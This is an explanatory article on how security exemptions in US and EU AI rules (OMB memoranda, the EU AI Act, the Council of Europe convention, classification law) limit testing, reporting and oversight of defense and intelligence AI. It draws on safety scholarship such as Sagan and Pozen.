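# Security Exemptions and the Oversight of Defense and Security AI

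## What security exemptions and safety transparency rules are

A security exemption, or security carve-out, is a provision that frees defense, intelligence or other national security activity from a rule that binds others. Legislatures and presidents have written such provisions into freedom of information laws, environmental laws and, in the last few years, rules on artificial intelligence. These exemptions often limit a safety transparency regime, which is a set of rules that specify who must disclose, test or report what about a hazardous activity, and to whom.

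The usual reason for the exemptions is that adversaries can read public filings too. The concern is that armies and intelligence services may use AI for some of its most dangerous purposes, such as choosing targets or breaking into networks. If an exemption removes the duty to test along with the duty to publish, the riskiest systems could end up with the least oversight. Whether that happens is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what independent overseers can see, not just what the public can see.

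### One model, two buyers

Suppose a company sells the same general-purpose language model to a hospital run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and to the US Army. Both buyers have the same legal starting point because they answer to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies. Its main rules on AI are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

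On paper, the hospital's copy faces more demanding requirements. OMB calls an AI use "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. For these uses, VA must test the model before deployment, complete an impact assessment, arrange an independent review, and stop using the AI if it cannot meet the minimum practices. VA must also keep a yearly inventory of its AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required VA to submit that inventory to OMB by December 22, 2025, and release a public version by January 28, 2026.

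Agencies have been looser in practice. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which staff were using to draft clinical notes and summarize patient care. VA had not treated either tool as requiring the minimum practices. Its leaders likened the tools to search engines and stressed the individual user's responsibility. Yet VA treated Ambient AI Scribe, a dedicated product that does much the same documentation work, as high-impact.

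The duties that apply to the Army's copy depend on which system the Army puts it in. If the system helps commanders direct troops, none of OMB's duties apply, because OMB exempts any AI that works as a component of a national security system. NIST, the US standards agency, reproduces the definition of that term in its glossary. The definition covers information systems that involve intelligence, national security cryptology, command and control of military forces, or equipment integral to a weapon. It also covers systems critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions, but routine payroll, finance, logistics and personnel systems do not count as mission-critical. Finally, it covers any system that an agency protects at all times under the procedures for classified information, whatever the system does.

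The Army might use the same model, on an ordinary unclassified network, to help decide which soldiers to promote. Because that is personnel management, OMB's testing and assessment duties would apply if the use is high-impact. The use would still not appear in the public inventory, because OMB exempts the whole Defense Department (which the current administration calls the Department of War). But if a defense official waived one of the testing duties, the department would have to publish a summary of the waiver, because OMB exempts only the intelligence agencies from that requirement. Those agencies are also exempt from the testing duties, though OMB encourages them to follow the practices.

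Whether an exemption applies therefore depends on how a model is used and who owns the system, not on the model itself. A copy used on the battlefield is still subject to rules. The Department of Defense has guidance on the cybersecurity risks of AI systems, from acquisition to disposal, and a separate directive on autonomy in weapons. In a June 2026 White House memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, President Trump ordered officials to write a governance policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days and to match OMB's civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". The memorandum also orders testing and evaluation, and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for keeping AI use within the law. It is still unclear who outside that chain of command can check that they do so.

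### What there is to see, and who might see it

Five items cover most of what an outsider would want to know about either copy of the model:

- that the system exists
- the rules that bind it
- its test results
- its incidents
- any enforcement against the people who build or run it

Four audiences might learn each of these. The public is the largest. The legislature can demand information that the public never gets. A cleared overseer is a person or body outside the program's chain of command that is authorized to see its secrets. The standard example is an inspector general with the right clearances. The fourth audience is the chain of command itself, the line of superiors through whom orders pass.

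OMB doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. It is outside the agencies that report to it, but its director serves the same president as the heads of those agencies. It can collect facts an agency would rather keep to itself, but it is poorly placed to challenge a program the president favors.

A regime may require disclosure for only some of the twenty combinations of five items and four audiences. Even the rules that apply to the hospital, which has no security exemption, give the public only a partial view. The public can read OMB's rules and learn from the inventory that a system exists. For a deployed high-impact use, the agency reports on the form whether it conducted pre-deployment testing and whether a monitoring process exists, but the form has no fields for test results or incidents. For about twenty common uses of commercial AI, such as drafting documents and summarizing long reports,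 an agency need only certify that it uses AI for that purpose, unless the use is high-impact.

Even the people in charge of an AI system may not learn about its incidents. VA hospitals report medical errors and near misses through a general patient safety system. The VA Office of Inspector General found no AI-specific way to report and no method for tagging AI-written notes, so VA could not readily detect a pattern of AI-related errors. This affects any comparison with the Army, because the fair baseline for an exempt system is what overseers actually learn about similar systems without an exemption, which may be rather little.

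### Three kinds of carve-out

Drafters have three main ways of making room for security, and they differ in what they take away.

A scope exclusion puts a system outside a law, so that none of the law's duties apply. OMB's treatment of national security systems is one example. The exclusion hides a system from the public and, more seriously, removes the duty to create records about it. If nobody else orders a test, there are no results for a cleared overseer to read or a commander to act on. A congressional committee or an inspector general may still investigate, but only on its own authority and without the records the law would have produced.

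How much an exemption matters depends on whether other rules cover the exempt uses. In 2024 the Biden administration tried to cover every federal use of AI with either OMB's rules or the framework that accompanied the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI*. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, the framework called for realistic testing and independent evaluation of high-impact uses, and for a yearly inventory that went to the president's national security adviser. Agencies therefore still had to make an inventory for uses excluded from OMB's rules, but for a different audience. In June 2026 the White House rescinded the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance and ordered a replacement policy. It also ordered a classified annex, so the public knows that some of the substitute rules exist but cannot read them.

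A disclosure exemption leaves an agency's duties in place but lets it withhold the results from the public. On its own, it doesn't limit what the other three audiences can see. The best-known example is in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone a right to federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 1, whose text appears in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*, covers records that are "in fact properly classified". Similarly, an agency may remove an entry from the public version of OMB's inventory on grounds such as the FOIA exemptions, but the entry still goes to OMB, marked as withheld. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest.

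A waiver is an official's decision to lift a duty in a particular case. Under OMB's rules, an agency's chief AI officer may waive a minimum practice for a specific application after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must recertify it every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency then publishes a summary with the justification. If the use is secret, the agency must still publish how many uses have a waiver and how many requirements are waived for each. This is a good solution because it shows the public how extensive the waivers are without revealing to adversaries which uses they cover.

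Waivers do not have to be this open. Under the June 2026 memorandum, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. Agency heads report these exceptions in writing to two presidential advisers, and the memorandum does not provide for a public summary.

Item by item, the usual effects are these:

| Item | Scope exclusion | Disclosure exemption | Waiver |
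|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the system | No duty to list it, so the public loses sight of it and overseers must find it themselves | The public may lose the entry; overseers keep it | Stays visible unless the agency also withholds the entry |
| Rules that bind it | Substitute rules may exist, and may be secret | The public can still read them | The public can read them and may learn which one an official lifted |
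| Test results | May not exist for anyone | Exist, but out of public view | Do not exist if the official lifted the testing duty and nobody tests anyway |
| Incidents | Only internal channels, if the program has any | Reports reach overseers and not the public | Unchanged unless the official lifted the reporting duty |
| Enforcement | None under the excluded law | Possible, though the public may never hear of it | None for the lifted duty |

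Real regimes stack these devices. OMB's has all three at once.

### Classified and controlled information

Many disclosure exemptions depend on classification, the executive's formal restriction of information whose release could damage national security. In the United States, classification rests mainly on a presidential order, the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An official may mark information Confidential if its unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage to national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and the information must belong to one of eight categories. One category covers military plans, weapons systems and operations. Another covers the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and installations that relate to national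 security, which includes the information produced by a safety test of a military AI system.

President Obama's order limits classification in several ways. Officials must not classify information if they have significant doubt about the need to, and if they doubt which level is right, they must choose the lower one. No information may stay classified indefinitely. Above all, officials may not classify anything in order to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error", to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. OMB borrowed nearly the same language for its AI inventory rules, which forbid withholding an entry to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment.

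The ban is limited because it concerns only the purpose of classification. A test report that would both embarrass a program and help an enemy can lawfully be secret if the official classifies it because it would help an enemy. Under the order, authorized holders of the information, who are insiders, are expected to challenge improper classifications. They have a right to review by an impartial official or panel and to protection from retribution, but outsiders cannot use this procedure to contest a document they have never seen. The order also lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts if the whole reveals something that the parts do not. An inventory of military AI uses could well be such a compilation.

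Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is a separate, lower category of US government information that is not classified but carries handling restrictions. The restrictions come from a law, regulation or government-wide policy, for instance on privacy or export-controlled technical data, and an official can apply the label without identifying any damage to national security. In a 2026 notice on the use of AI tools, the Information Security Oversight Office treats classified information and CUI as distinct. An overseer without a security clearance may be able to read CUI, but the label can still keep a test report off a public website.

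Classifying a system can also exempt it from OMB's rules entirely, because the definition of a national security system includes systems that agencies protect as classified. Classification can therefore remove the duty to produce the results, as well as limit who may read them.

### The claim in three parts

In Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations* (2023), two participants in the US Senate's AI forums objected to exempting security agencies from independent evaluation and real-world testing, which they called a "two-tiered approach." They wanted one baseline for the whole government, with narrow and transparent modifications, and a new independent oversight body. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (June 2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, called the new presidential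 memorandum's language on constitutional rights lip service.

The general claim behind such criticism, that exemptions leave the riskiest systems with the least oversight, combines three propositions. Each could be true while the others are false:

1. Exempt systems carry more risk than the systems that the rules cover.
2. Exempt systems receive less oversight of every kind, and not only less publicity.
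3. The exemption is the cause of the difference.

Legal exemptions do not closely follow how hazardous a system is, so the proposition about risk is less obvious in general than it sounds for weapons. A classified scheduling tool is exempt, while a hospital chatbot that drafts notes about patients' care is not. Accident histories from secret and exempted programs are the most direct evidence, provided there is some civilian activity to compare them with. Environmental cases add evidence of the harm that exempt military activities can do. Theory can suggest why secrecy might make accidents more likely, or in some circumstances less likely, but accident rates cannot be determined from theory alone.

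The text of AI laws shows who loses the right to see which information. Freedom of information lawsuits and statistics measure almost only what the public can see, so even a dismal record there would not prove the proposition about oversight. Government audits and the records of watchdogs with access to secrets are the evidence that counts. The Just Security essay objects that little public information exists about security agencies' AI, but it also cites a case in which an independent overseer found and reported a serious fault. In 2017, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that five pilot programs for monitoring social media had failed to measure whether they worked.

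Causation is the hardest of the three to establish, because oversight can be weak for reasons that have nothing to do with security. No security exemption covered VA's chat tools; the department had not put them in the category that triggers safeguards. An exemption can also be a by-product of the law behind a rule. When commenters pressed OMB about national security systems, OMB (2024) replied that the risks of those systems needed proper management but that the legal authorities behind its guidance made it inappropriate to include the systems. The most useful evidence comes from comparing similar programs on either side of an exemption, or one program before and after a court or legislature changed what the exemption covers. Audits of unexempted agencies serve as a control. In VA's case, the inspector general published the findings, and VA officials agreed to evaluate the chat tools as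 high-impact. The corresponding test for an exempt program is whether an inspector with clearance can find the same kind of fault and get it corrected when the public cannot read the report.

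## Arguments over secrecy and safety

A person can defend security exemptions without believing that military AI is safe, on the grounds that adversaries may also read the safety reports. An army that publishes its errors may show an enemy where to attack, whereas a hospital's error reports give little help to anyone who wants to hurt its patients. Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, a law review article on government secrets, calls protection against such adversaries the "quintessential justification for state secrecy."

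### The case for exemptions

Suppose testers discover that a model for spotting vehicles in drone footage misses trucks under a particular kind of netting. The developer and the commanders who rely on the model need to know. But an enemy who reads the test report can buy the netting within days, while retraining the model and sending it back to units may take months. Publishing the report would make the soldiers who depend on the model less safe until they receive the retrained version.

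Secrecy can also protect the tests. Published questions can end up in the training data of later models, whose scores then rise without any gain in ability. They also reveal which dangers an agency checks for and which it ignores. These are good reasons to hide the questions, but much weaker reasons to hide the score, and they do not justify hiding that a test took place.

Defenders add that exempt systems are still subject to discipline and law. Commanders answer to their superiors for what their units do. *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense* (Cheverton, 2025) notes that the law of armed conflict, rather than domestic legislation, covers AI that armed forces use in operations. That law restricts attacks on civilians but has few rules on testing software or reporting near misses.

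The paper, published by the Atlantic Council think tank and sponsored by the defense AI company PrimerAI, is mainly about how civilian rules can affect armed forces even where the law exempts them, because armed forces buy AI from companies that also serve civilians. Rules for general-purpose models change what companies offer to everyone. Limits on police surveillance shrink the market for tools that counterterrorism agencies also want, which raises the price. Restrictions on data transfers can make it harder to develop systems with allies. A public registry that leaves out every military model might still list the commercial models they are based on, which could help an attacker.

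Civilian rules could plausibly slow or weaken defense in these ways, but how much they do so has to be measured. Still, Cheverton predicts that relying on exemptions will probably fail, and urges defense officials to adopt civilian technical standards, risk assessments and safety tools where they can. Doing so would save money and help where military and civilian aircraft share airspace. So at least some people who worry about regulatory burdens on defense see common safety standards as a way to reduce those burdens.

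### What organizations learn on their own

Exemptions are easier to accept if armed forces can find and fix their own faults. They have an obvious motive to do so. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made a similar argument about nuclear weapons, saying that countries that own them will take good care of them because they have every incentive to. High reliability theory suggests how armed forces might succeed. Its proponents hold that an organization can run dangerous systems extremely safely if it makes safety its priority, builds in backups, trains constantly and learns from its mistakes.

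The rival school is normal accidents theory, founded by the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unplanned ways that operators cannot readily understand, and which have so little slack that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) used formerly classified archives to compare the two theories with the history of US nuclear weapons. According to Borrie's *A Limit to Safety* (2014), the American system for controlling nuclear weapons turned out to have all the characteristics that normal accidents theory describes.

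Sagan also added office politics to the theory, the part that matters most for exemptions. A country may want its weapons to be safe, but the people who handle them also want to keep their jobs. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with Waltz, Sagan explains that leaders have good reason to blame accidents on junior operators, because doing so clears the leaders of responsibility and firing an operator usually costs less than changing a procedure. Operators know this, so they avoid reporting incidents when they can. A strong organizational culture can make the problem worse by encouraging worry about reputation, disdain for outsiders' opinions and even cover-ups.

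One of Sagan's cases counts against the claim that the chain of command provides enough oversight. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them independently, a serious violation of the safety rules. An investigation followed the crisis, but someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from learning what the officers had done. Commanders could not correct a violation that their subordinates had hidden from them. Sagan found that the military did not change the relevant procedures after this and two other dangerous incidents in the same crisis, and that US forces repeated the accident-prone operations during a nuclear alert in 1973.

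Holding operators responsible may also come too late. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces several military accidents to the way officials and contractors acquired and developed the software, and concludes that these choices "set end-users up to fail." Pre-deployment testing is meant to catch such faults. If an exemption removes the duty to test, a commander may end up disciplining a soldier for a defect that was already in the software at delivery.

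Outsiders can be useful without publicity. According to Sagan, the US Air Force neglected long-range missiles in favor of bombers until civilian Pentagon officials threatened to create a separate missile agency. But people who know about a problem may achieve little without the authority to fix it. Borrie describes how nuclear scientists at the Sandia laboratory proposed extra safety devices for warheads in the 1970s, and how the Air Force resisted because it preferred to spend the money on new weapons.

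None of this quite shows that secrecy is to blame. Nurses also fear punishment for reporting mistakes, and VA hospitals had gaps in incident reporting without any security exemption. Sagan's history is stronger evidence that organizations in general police themselves badly than that exempt organizations are worse at it. A comparison within the nuclear industry is better evidence about secrecy. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, write that nuclear operators routinely share safety incidents and lessons through international organizations, but that "nothing comparable exists" for nuclear security, which covers threats such as theft and sabotage. Secrecy is a plausible explanation for the difference, but Bunn and Sagan do not test it against others, such as embarrassment at admitting a theft.

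### Opaque models and lethal uses

Even insiders may not understand the AI systems they use. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls this a "double black box", an opaque model inside an already secret decision process. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks argues that this will make it harder to tell whether an action was lawful or wise, and who was at fault when it goes wrong. Deeks's concern is that secrecy can make officials sloppy and prone to groupthink, not that they have bad intent. People with different missions can help correct this. Reviewing Deeks's book on the subject in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) observes that national security agencies do most of their work in classified settings.

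A hospital using the same model faces the same opacity, but secrecy can make it harder for an inspector to work around. An inspector can read a written rule for selecting targets and object to it. With an opaque model, the inspector depends much more on records of how the model behaves, especially test results and incident reports, and a scope exclusion puts those records at risk.

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that policymakers have concentrated on whether AI might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and have neglected the systems that armed forces already use for surveillance and targeting. They cite Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, three systems used in Gaza, whose error-prone predictions they say contributed to a large civilian death toll. Those systems were not built on general-purpose models like those behind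 ChatGPT, but the paper describes proposals to use such models for similar work.

The exemption that Khlaaf and colleagues criticize came from a computing threshold, not an explicit security carve-out. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models that used mainly biological data. Almost no model passed the threshold in 2024, so military uses of smaller models did not have to be reported. A rule can therefore miss lethal systems even if nobody wrote an exemption for them. This supports the claim that some systems outside the rules carry grave risks, but it does not show how often they fail or who inside the government checks them.

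Khlaaf and colleagues also weaken the argument that secrecy protects military models from attack. An adversary can query a model and use its answers to recover some of its training data or train a copy. If the military version is based on a commercial model, an adversary can look for weaknesses in the commercial one. Hiding a test report would then delay attackers less than the netting example suggests, and soldiers who cannot read the report would not be warned. Cheverton's worry about registries is still partly justified, because an attacker first has to know which commercial model to study. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) goes further and argues that lowering safety thresholds to help the United States compete with China may put its forces at a disadvantage, by putting unreliable models that adversaries can exploit into critical systems.

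Many exempt systems are used far from any battlefield. The Just Security essay against carve-outs, which called for common baseline rules with narrow, published exceptions, focuses on systems that affect people in the United States. One is the Department of Homeland Security's Automated Targeting System, which uses secret algorithms to choose travelers for extra scrutiny. The essay calls for agencies to test such programs, and also to train staff, consult stakeholders, reduce harms such as discrimination and give people a way to seek redress. An agency could do most of that without publishing anything an enemy could use.

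Governments also sometimes make security claims for systems that have little to do with security. Prabu and Wisniak (2026), in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, describe BOSCO, an algorithm that the Spanish government uses to decide who gets help with electricity bills. Civio, a civil society group, asked for the source code in 2018, and the government refused on national security grounds. Spain's Supreme Court rejected that justification in 2025 and ordered the government to give access. The Serbian government gave a similar reason for refusing to show its social services algorithm to the country's equality commissioner. Two cases cannot show how common this is, but the Spanish one shows why courts need to be willing to review security claims, since Civio would otherwise have had to accept the government's claim.

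### Deep and shallow secrets

Pozen's article distinguishes secrets that leave room for oversight from those that prevent it. A secret is shallow if ordinary citizens understand that the government is withholding something and can roughly estimate what it is. A secret is deep if a small group of similar officials hides its existence, so that outsiders cannot learn about it, check it or influence it. Photographs of detainee abuse, for example, are a shallow secret if an agency admits that it has them but will not release them, and a deep one if no outsider has any idea that they might exist.

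Most secrets fall between the two. According to Pozen, a secret's depth depends on how many people know, what kinds of people they are, how much they know and how soon they find out. The kinds of people can matter more than the number. In Pozen's example, telling a few Justice Department lawyers about a CIA assassination plot may change the outcome, because their duties differ from the plotters' and they can object or take the matter to others. Telling one inspector general about a military AI system may likewise add a stronger check than telling a hundred more engineers on the same program.

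The depth of a secret matters because oversight usually starts with a question. A citizen who knows that the Army is withholding a model's error rate can request it, sue for it or ask a member of Congress to demand it. If nobody outside the program knows that the model exists, nobody outside can ask about it, and outsiders' ability to oversee and criticize is, in Pozen's words, "not simply inhibited but nullified." Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010), a post on the National Security Archive's blog, points out that people who use FOIA can hardly request information they do not know exists.

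The distinction also narrows the case for secrecy. Officials may need privacy to speak frankly, but that requires hiding only what they say. Everyone knows that US Supreme Court justices discuss cases in private, and the discussions seem to work well enough. Deep secrecy may also cause leaks, because an official who objects to a program has fewer people to complain to. Pozen suggests that this happened when a Justice Department lawyer, Thomas Tamm, told the *New York Times* about the Bush administration's Terrorist Surveillance Program.

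Still, it is sometimes useful to hide even the existence of a secret. If outsiders learned that the CIA had a covert scheme of some kind, they might interpret events abroad differently and work out what it was. Officials may not be able to tell how much they can reveal before the rest becomes obvious. A similar concern could apply to an AI system that is useful only as long as an enemy does not suspect that such a thing is possible.

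Notice can also be too vague to help. During World War II, Americans knew their government was developing weapons, but few could have anticipated an atomic bomb. Similarly, a statement that the Defense Department uses AI would give little notice of a program that selects targets without human review.

By Pozen's measure, secret waivers are shallow secrets because OMB publishes counts of them, and the classified annex announced in the June 2026 memorandum is fairly shallow too. A scope exclusion with no substitute inventory is more worrying because a system can then become a deep secret without anyone deciding that it should.

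Security testing shows how much an agency might disclose. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of 120 types of tamper-indicating seals, which found that testers could defeat all of them without detection, in about five minutes on average. From this result, a plant manager learns not to rely on seals alone, while a thief learns that seals are worth attacking but not how to defeat a particular one. Some disclosures of this kind will do more harm than others, and an agency could weigh them one by one.

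### Counting incidents when part of the record is missing

The dispute is hard to settle by comparing accident rates because secrecy affects the records needed for the comparison. Borrie notes that US nuclear weapons were involved in thousands of incidents during the Cold War, and that the full extent became known only after the government released information under FOIA.

Suppose, for example, that a government runs 1,000 AI systems, and its reporting rules cover 900 of them and exempt the other 100. In one year, 18 of the covered systems (2%) and 10 of the exempt systems (10%) have a safety incident. For simplicity, assume that no system has more than one incident and that operators report every incident the rules cover.

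The regime records 18 of the 28 incidents. An analyst who divides 18 by 900 gets 2.0%, which is correct for the covered systems. But if the analyst assumes that the figure applies to the whole government, it is too low, because the true rate is 28 out of 1,000, or 2.8%. The public record would be identical if the exempt systems were perfectly safe or far more dangerous:

| Incident rate in exempt systems | Incidents in exempt systems | Incidents on record | Rate the analyst infers | True overall rate |
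|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 18 | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 2 | 18 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 10 | 18 | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 50 | 18 | 2.0% | 6.8% |

If *x* is the incident rate in exempt systems, the overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × *x*. Since *x* could be anything from 0% to 100%, the public record shows only that the overall rate is between 1.8% and 11.8%. Better reporting on the covered systems would not narrow that range. The analyst also has to know that there are 100 exempt systems to calculate even the range. If their number is a deep secret, the analyst may not realize that anything is missing.

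A cleared inspector who examined the records of 20 of the 100 exempt systems, chosen at random, would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten with an incident. A review of all 100 would give the exact rate, which the inspector might be able to publish without identifying any system. Both methods depend on the programs keeping honest records, which the Malmstrom case gives some reason to doubt.

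Even a complete count would not show that the exemption caused the difference. The exempt systems may operate in combat, where a 10% incident rate would be good, and they might do no better under civilian rules. A count also gives a misfiled form the same weight as a missile strike on the wrong house.

When the evidence is this thin, much depends on who has to prove their case. Sagan put the burden of proof on people who predict that nuclear weapons can be managed safely forever, and objected to their citing "a perfect safety record that never really existed." Defenders of exemptions could answer that those who want to impose new duties on armed forces should first show that the duties prevent accidents.

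### Where the sides disagree about facts

Part of the dispute is about values, such as how much military risk a democracy should accept in order to know what its forces are doing. But the sides also make different assumptions about facts:

- How much an enemy gains from a disclosure. Defenders think of detailed flaws that an enemy could exploit at once. Critics reply that an enemy can find many of them by probing commercial models, and that counts and summaries reveal much less.
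- Whether bad news travels up the chain of command. If operators usually report faults and commanders fix them, outside checks add less. Sagan's history suggests that both often fail to happen.
- Whether exempt systems undergo equivalent tests under other rules, and whether anyone outside the program sees the results.
- How long baseline safety duties delay military systems, and whether the delay does more harm than the faults that testing would catch.
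- Whether cleared overseers know which programs exist, can read their records and can get faults corrected.
- Whether exempt systems fail more often, or do more damage when they fail, than covered systems that do similar work.

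## What AI laws and orders exempt

Reading the rules can narrow the disagreement over whether exempt systems face equivalent duties elsewhere. In the European Union, that depends on the member state. In the United States, they largely did until June 2026, when the White House withdrew the equivalent rules and ordered new ones. California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) and mostly handle security through redactions.

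### The EU AI Act

The AI Act (2024) is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few practices outright and requires risk management, documentation, testing and human oversight for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the whole Act if they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion applies to private companies as well as governments. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces the provision along with the related recitals.

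The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, and Recital 24 explains how. (Recitals are the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they have no binding force of their own.) Suppose a company makes software that finds people in drone footage:

- The company sells it only to armies. The Act does not apply to the company or to the armies.
- The company sells it to armies and police forces. The company must make the product comply, but an army's own use of it is still exempt.
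- An army lends its copy to the police for a week to watch a demonstration. The Act applies to the police's use during that week, and the police must make sure the software complies.
- An intelligence agency buys a version made for mountain rescue teams. The agency's use is exempt, even if the agency modifies the software.

An army that buys a dual-use product, one with both civilian and military uses, therefore benefits from civilian testing without any duties of its own. The benefit shrinks if the army retrains the software, because the original test results may no longer apply. The police in the third case have a different problem, because the maker of a purely military product had no duty under the Act to write technical documentation or keep test records, and the police could hardly produce them in a week.

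A company or agency decides for itself whether its system is exempt from the EU AI Act, without needing approval. The national market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act can challenge that decision afterward. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* include a section on the exclusion. According to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission wants authorities to read exclusions narrowly to avoid undermining the Act's protections. A company that wrongly claims an exemption for a banned practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. But an authority first has to find out that the system exists, and the Act does not require anyone to register exempt systems.

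Police forces have less freedom than armies and intelligence agencies, which get a scope exclusion, so the regulator has no right to see those bodies' systems. Police must register their high-risk systems, but a disclosure exemption puts the entries in a non-public section of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. For exceptional reasons of public security, an authority can also grant police a form of waiver that lets them start using a system before its conformity assessment is complete.

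Much of this difference has not yet taken effect. *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a guide from the compliance software company Modulos, gives December 2, 2027 as the start date for the Act's duties on Annex III high-risk uses, which include policing.

### General-purpose models in military systems

Companies that sell language models to defense ministries usually have many other customers, and the AI Act's separate duties on providers of general-purpose models probably still apply to them despite the military exclusion. That exclusion, in Article 2(3), mentions only AI systems, whereas the exclusions for scientific research and for testing before release mention "AI systems or AI models". The difference suggests that the drafters deliberately left models out of the military exclusion. Modulos also concludes that the duties still bind the model's provider.

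According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents.

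The Commission can learn a good deal about the model inside a military system, and the public can learn a little, but neither has a right to learn about the system itself. If an army adapts the model to rank targets, the company's risk assessment may not cover the adapted version. The company also can't report incidents that the army doesn't tell it about.

The text of the AI Act does not settle whether it covers a model built only for armed forces. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system and then supplies that system or puts it into service. There is an exception for purely internal uses that do not affect people's rights, but it does not apply to models with systemic risk. On that reading, the developer of a very capable military model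 would have duties. But supplying a system exclusively to an army is outside the Act, so a government could argue that the model is too.

### Private companies and EU case law

The exclusion may also conflict with rulings of the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. In Privacy International, decided in 2020, the court held that EU privacy law covers national legislation that makes telecoms companies forward traffic and location data to intelligence agencies. In that case and others decided the same year, it rejected several governments' argument that EU privacy law did not apply to their security laws on phone and internet data. The governments had relied on the Treaty on European Union, under which national security is the sole responsibility of each member state.

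Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) draws from the La Quadrature du Net case a general rule that governments can use national security to escape EU law only for activities that don't involve private companies. The article argues that the AI Act contradicts this case law, which ranks above it, because the Act also exempts companies.

This argument is plausible but not conclusive. The Court was interpreting a privacy directive that already regulated telecoms companies, and it refused to let governments use a general security exclusion to exempt those companies. The legislators who wrote the AI Act, however, explicitly chose not to regulate exclusively military products. The question will probably stay open until someone brings a case, which could take a while because a person may never find out that an exempt system affected them.

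Other EU law still applies to some systems that are exempt from the AI Act. According to Verfassungsblog, data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights apply if an intelligence agency's AI system uses personal data that an internet provider or a police force collected. Data protection authorities may therefore be able to investigate a system that the AI Act's regulators cannot. They would examine what happens to the personal data, but not whether the system picks the right targets.

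The boundary of national security is also hard to draw. In La Quadrature du Net, the Court defined it in terms of activities that could seriously destabilize a country or threaten its population, such as terrorism. Public security, which remains subject to EU law, covers more general and permanent risks. But EU law also regulates the response to terrorism and cyberattacks, and a company has to classify its product before anyone knows which threats customers will use it against. Civil society groups fear that governments will stretch the exclusion to border control.

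According to Verfassungsblog, the exclusion will probably have little effect in practice, because security agencies depend on commercial suppliers, and a supplier with civilian customers would have to maintain a second, noncompliant product to use it. This reasoning seems right for translation software or document search, but it is less reassuring for targeting software, which has no civilian customers.

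### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in 2024. The convention requires states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law in their use of AI, and to set up independent oversight.

Article 3 of the convention distinguishes between defense and national security, which the AI Act treats alike. The convention does not cover matters of national defense. A state may choose whether to apply the convention to activities that protect national security interests. If it doesn't, those activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect its democratic institutions.

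The condition mostly restates obligations states already had. The European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security, as Verfassungsblog notes, so people can still sue a government whose intelligence services violate their rights with AI. But a lawsuit comes after the harm and requires evidence. Each government makes the initial decision about which of its activities concern national security, and the AI convention gives no outside body a right to inspect them.

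### National security systems in the United States

OMB's memorandum M-25-21, which contains the testing duties for the veterans' hospital in the earlier example, exempts national security systems no matter who owns them. The White House's cybersecurity memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, shows that civilian agencies also own or operate such systems, so the exemption extends beyond the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

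The public cannot tell how many systems are exempt, because OMB's inventory leaves them out. In 2022 GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found that even the Pentagon's own inventory of AI activities did not include classified ones.

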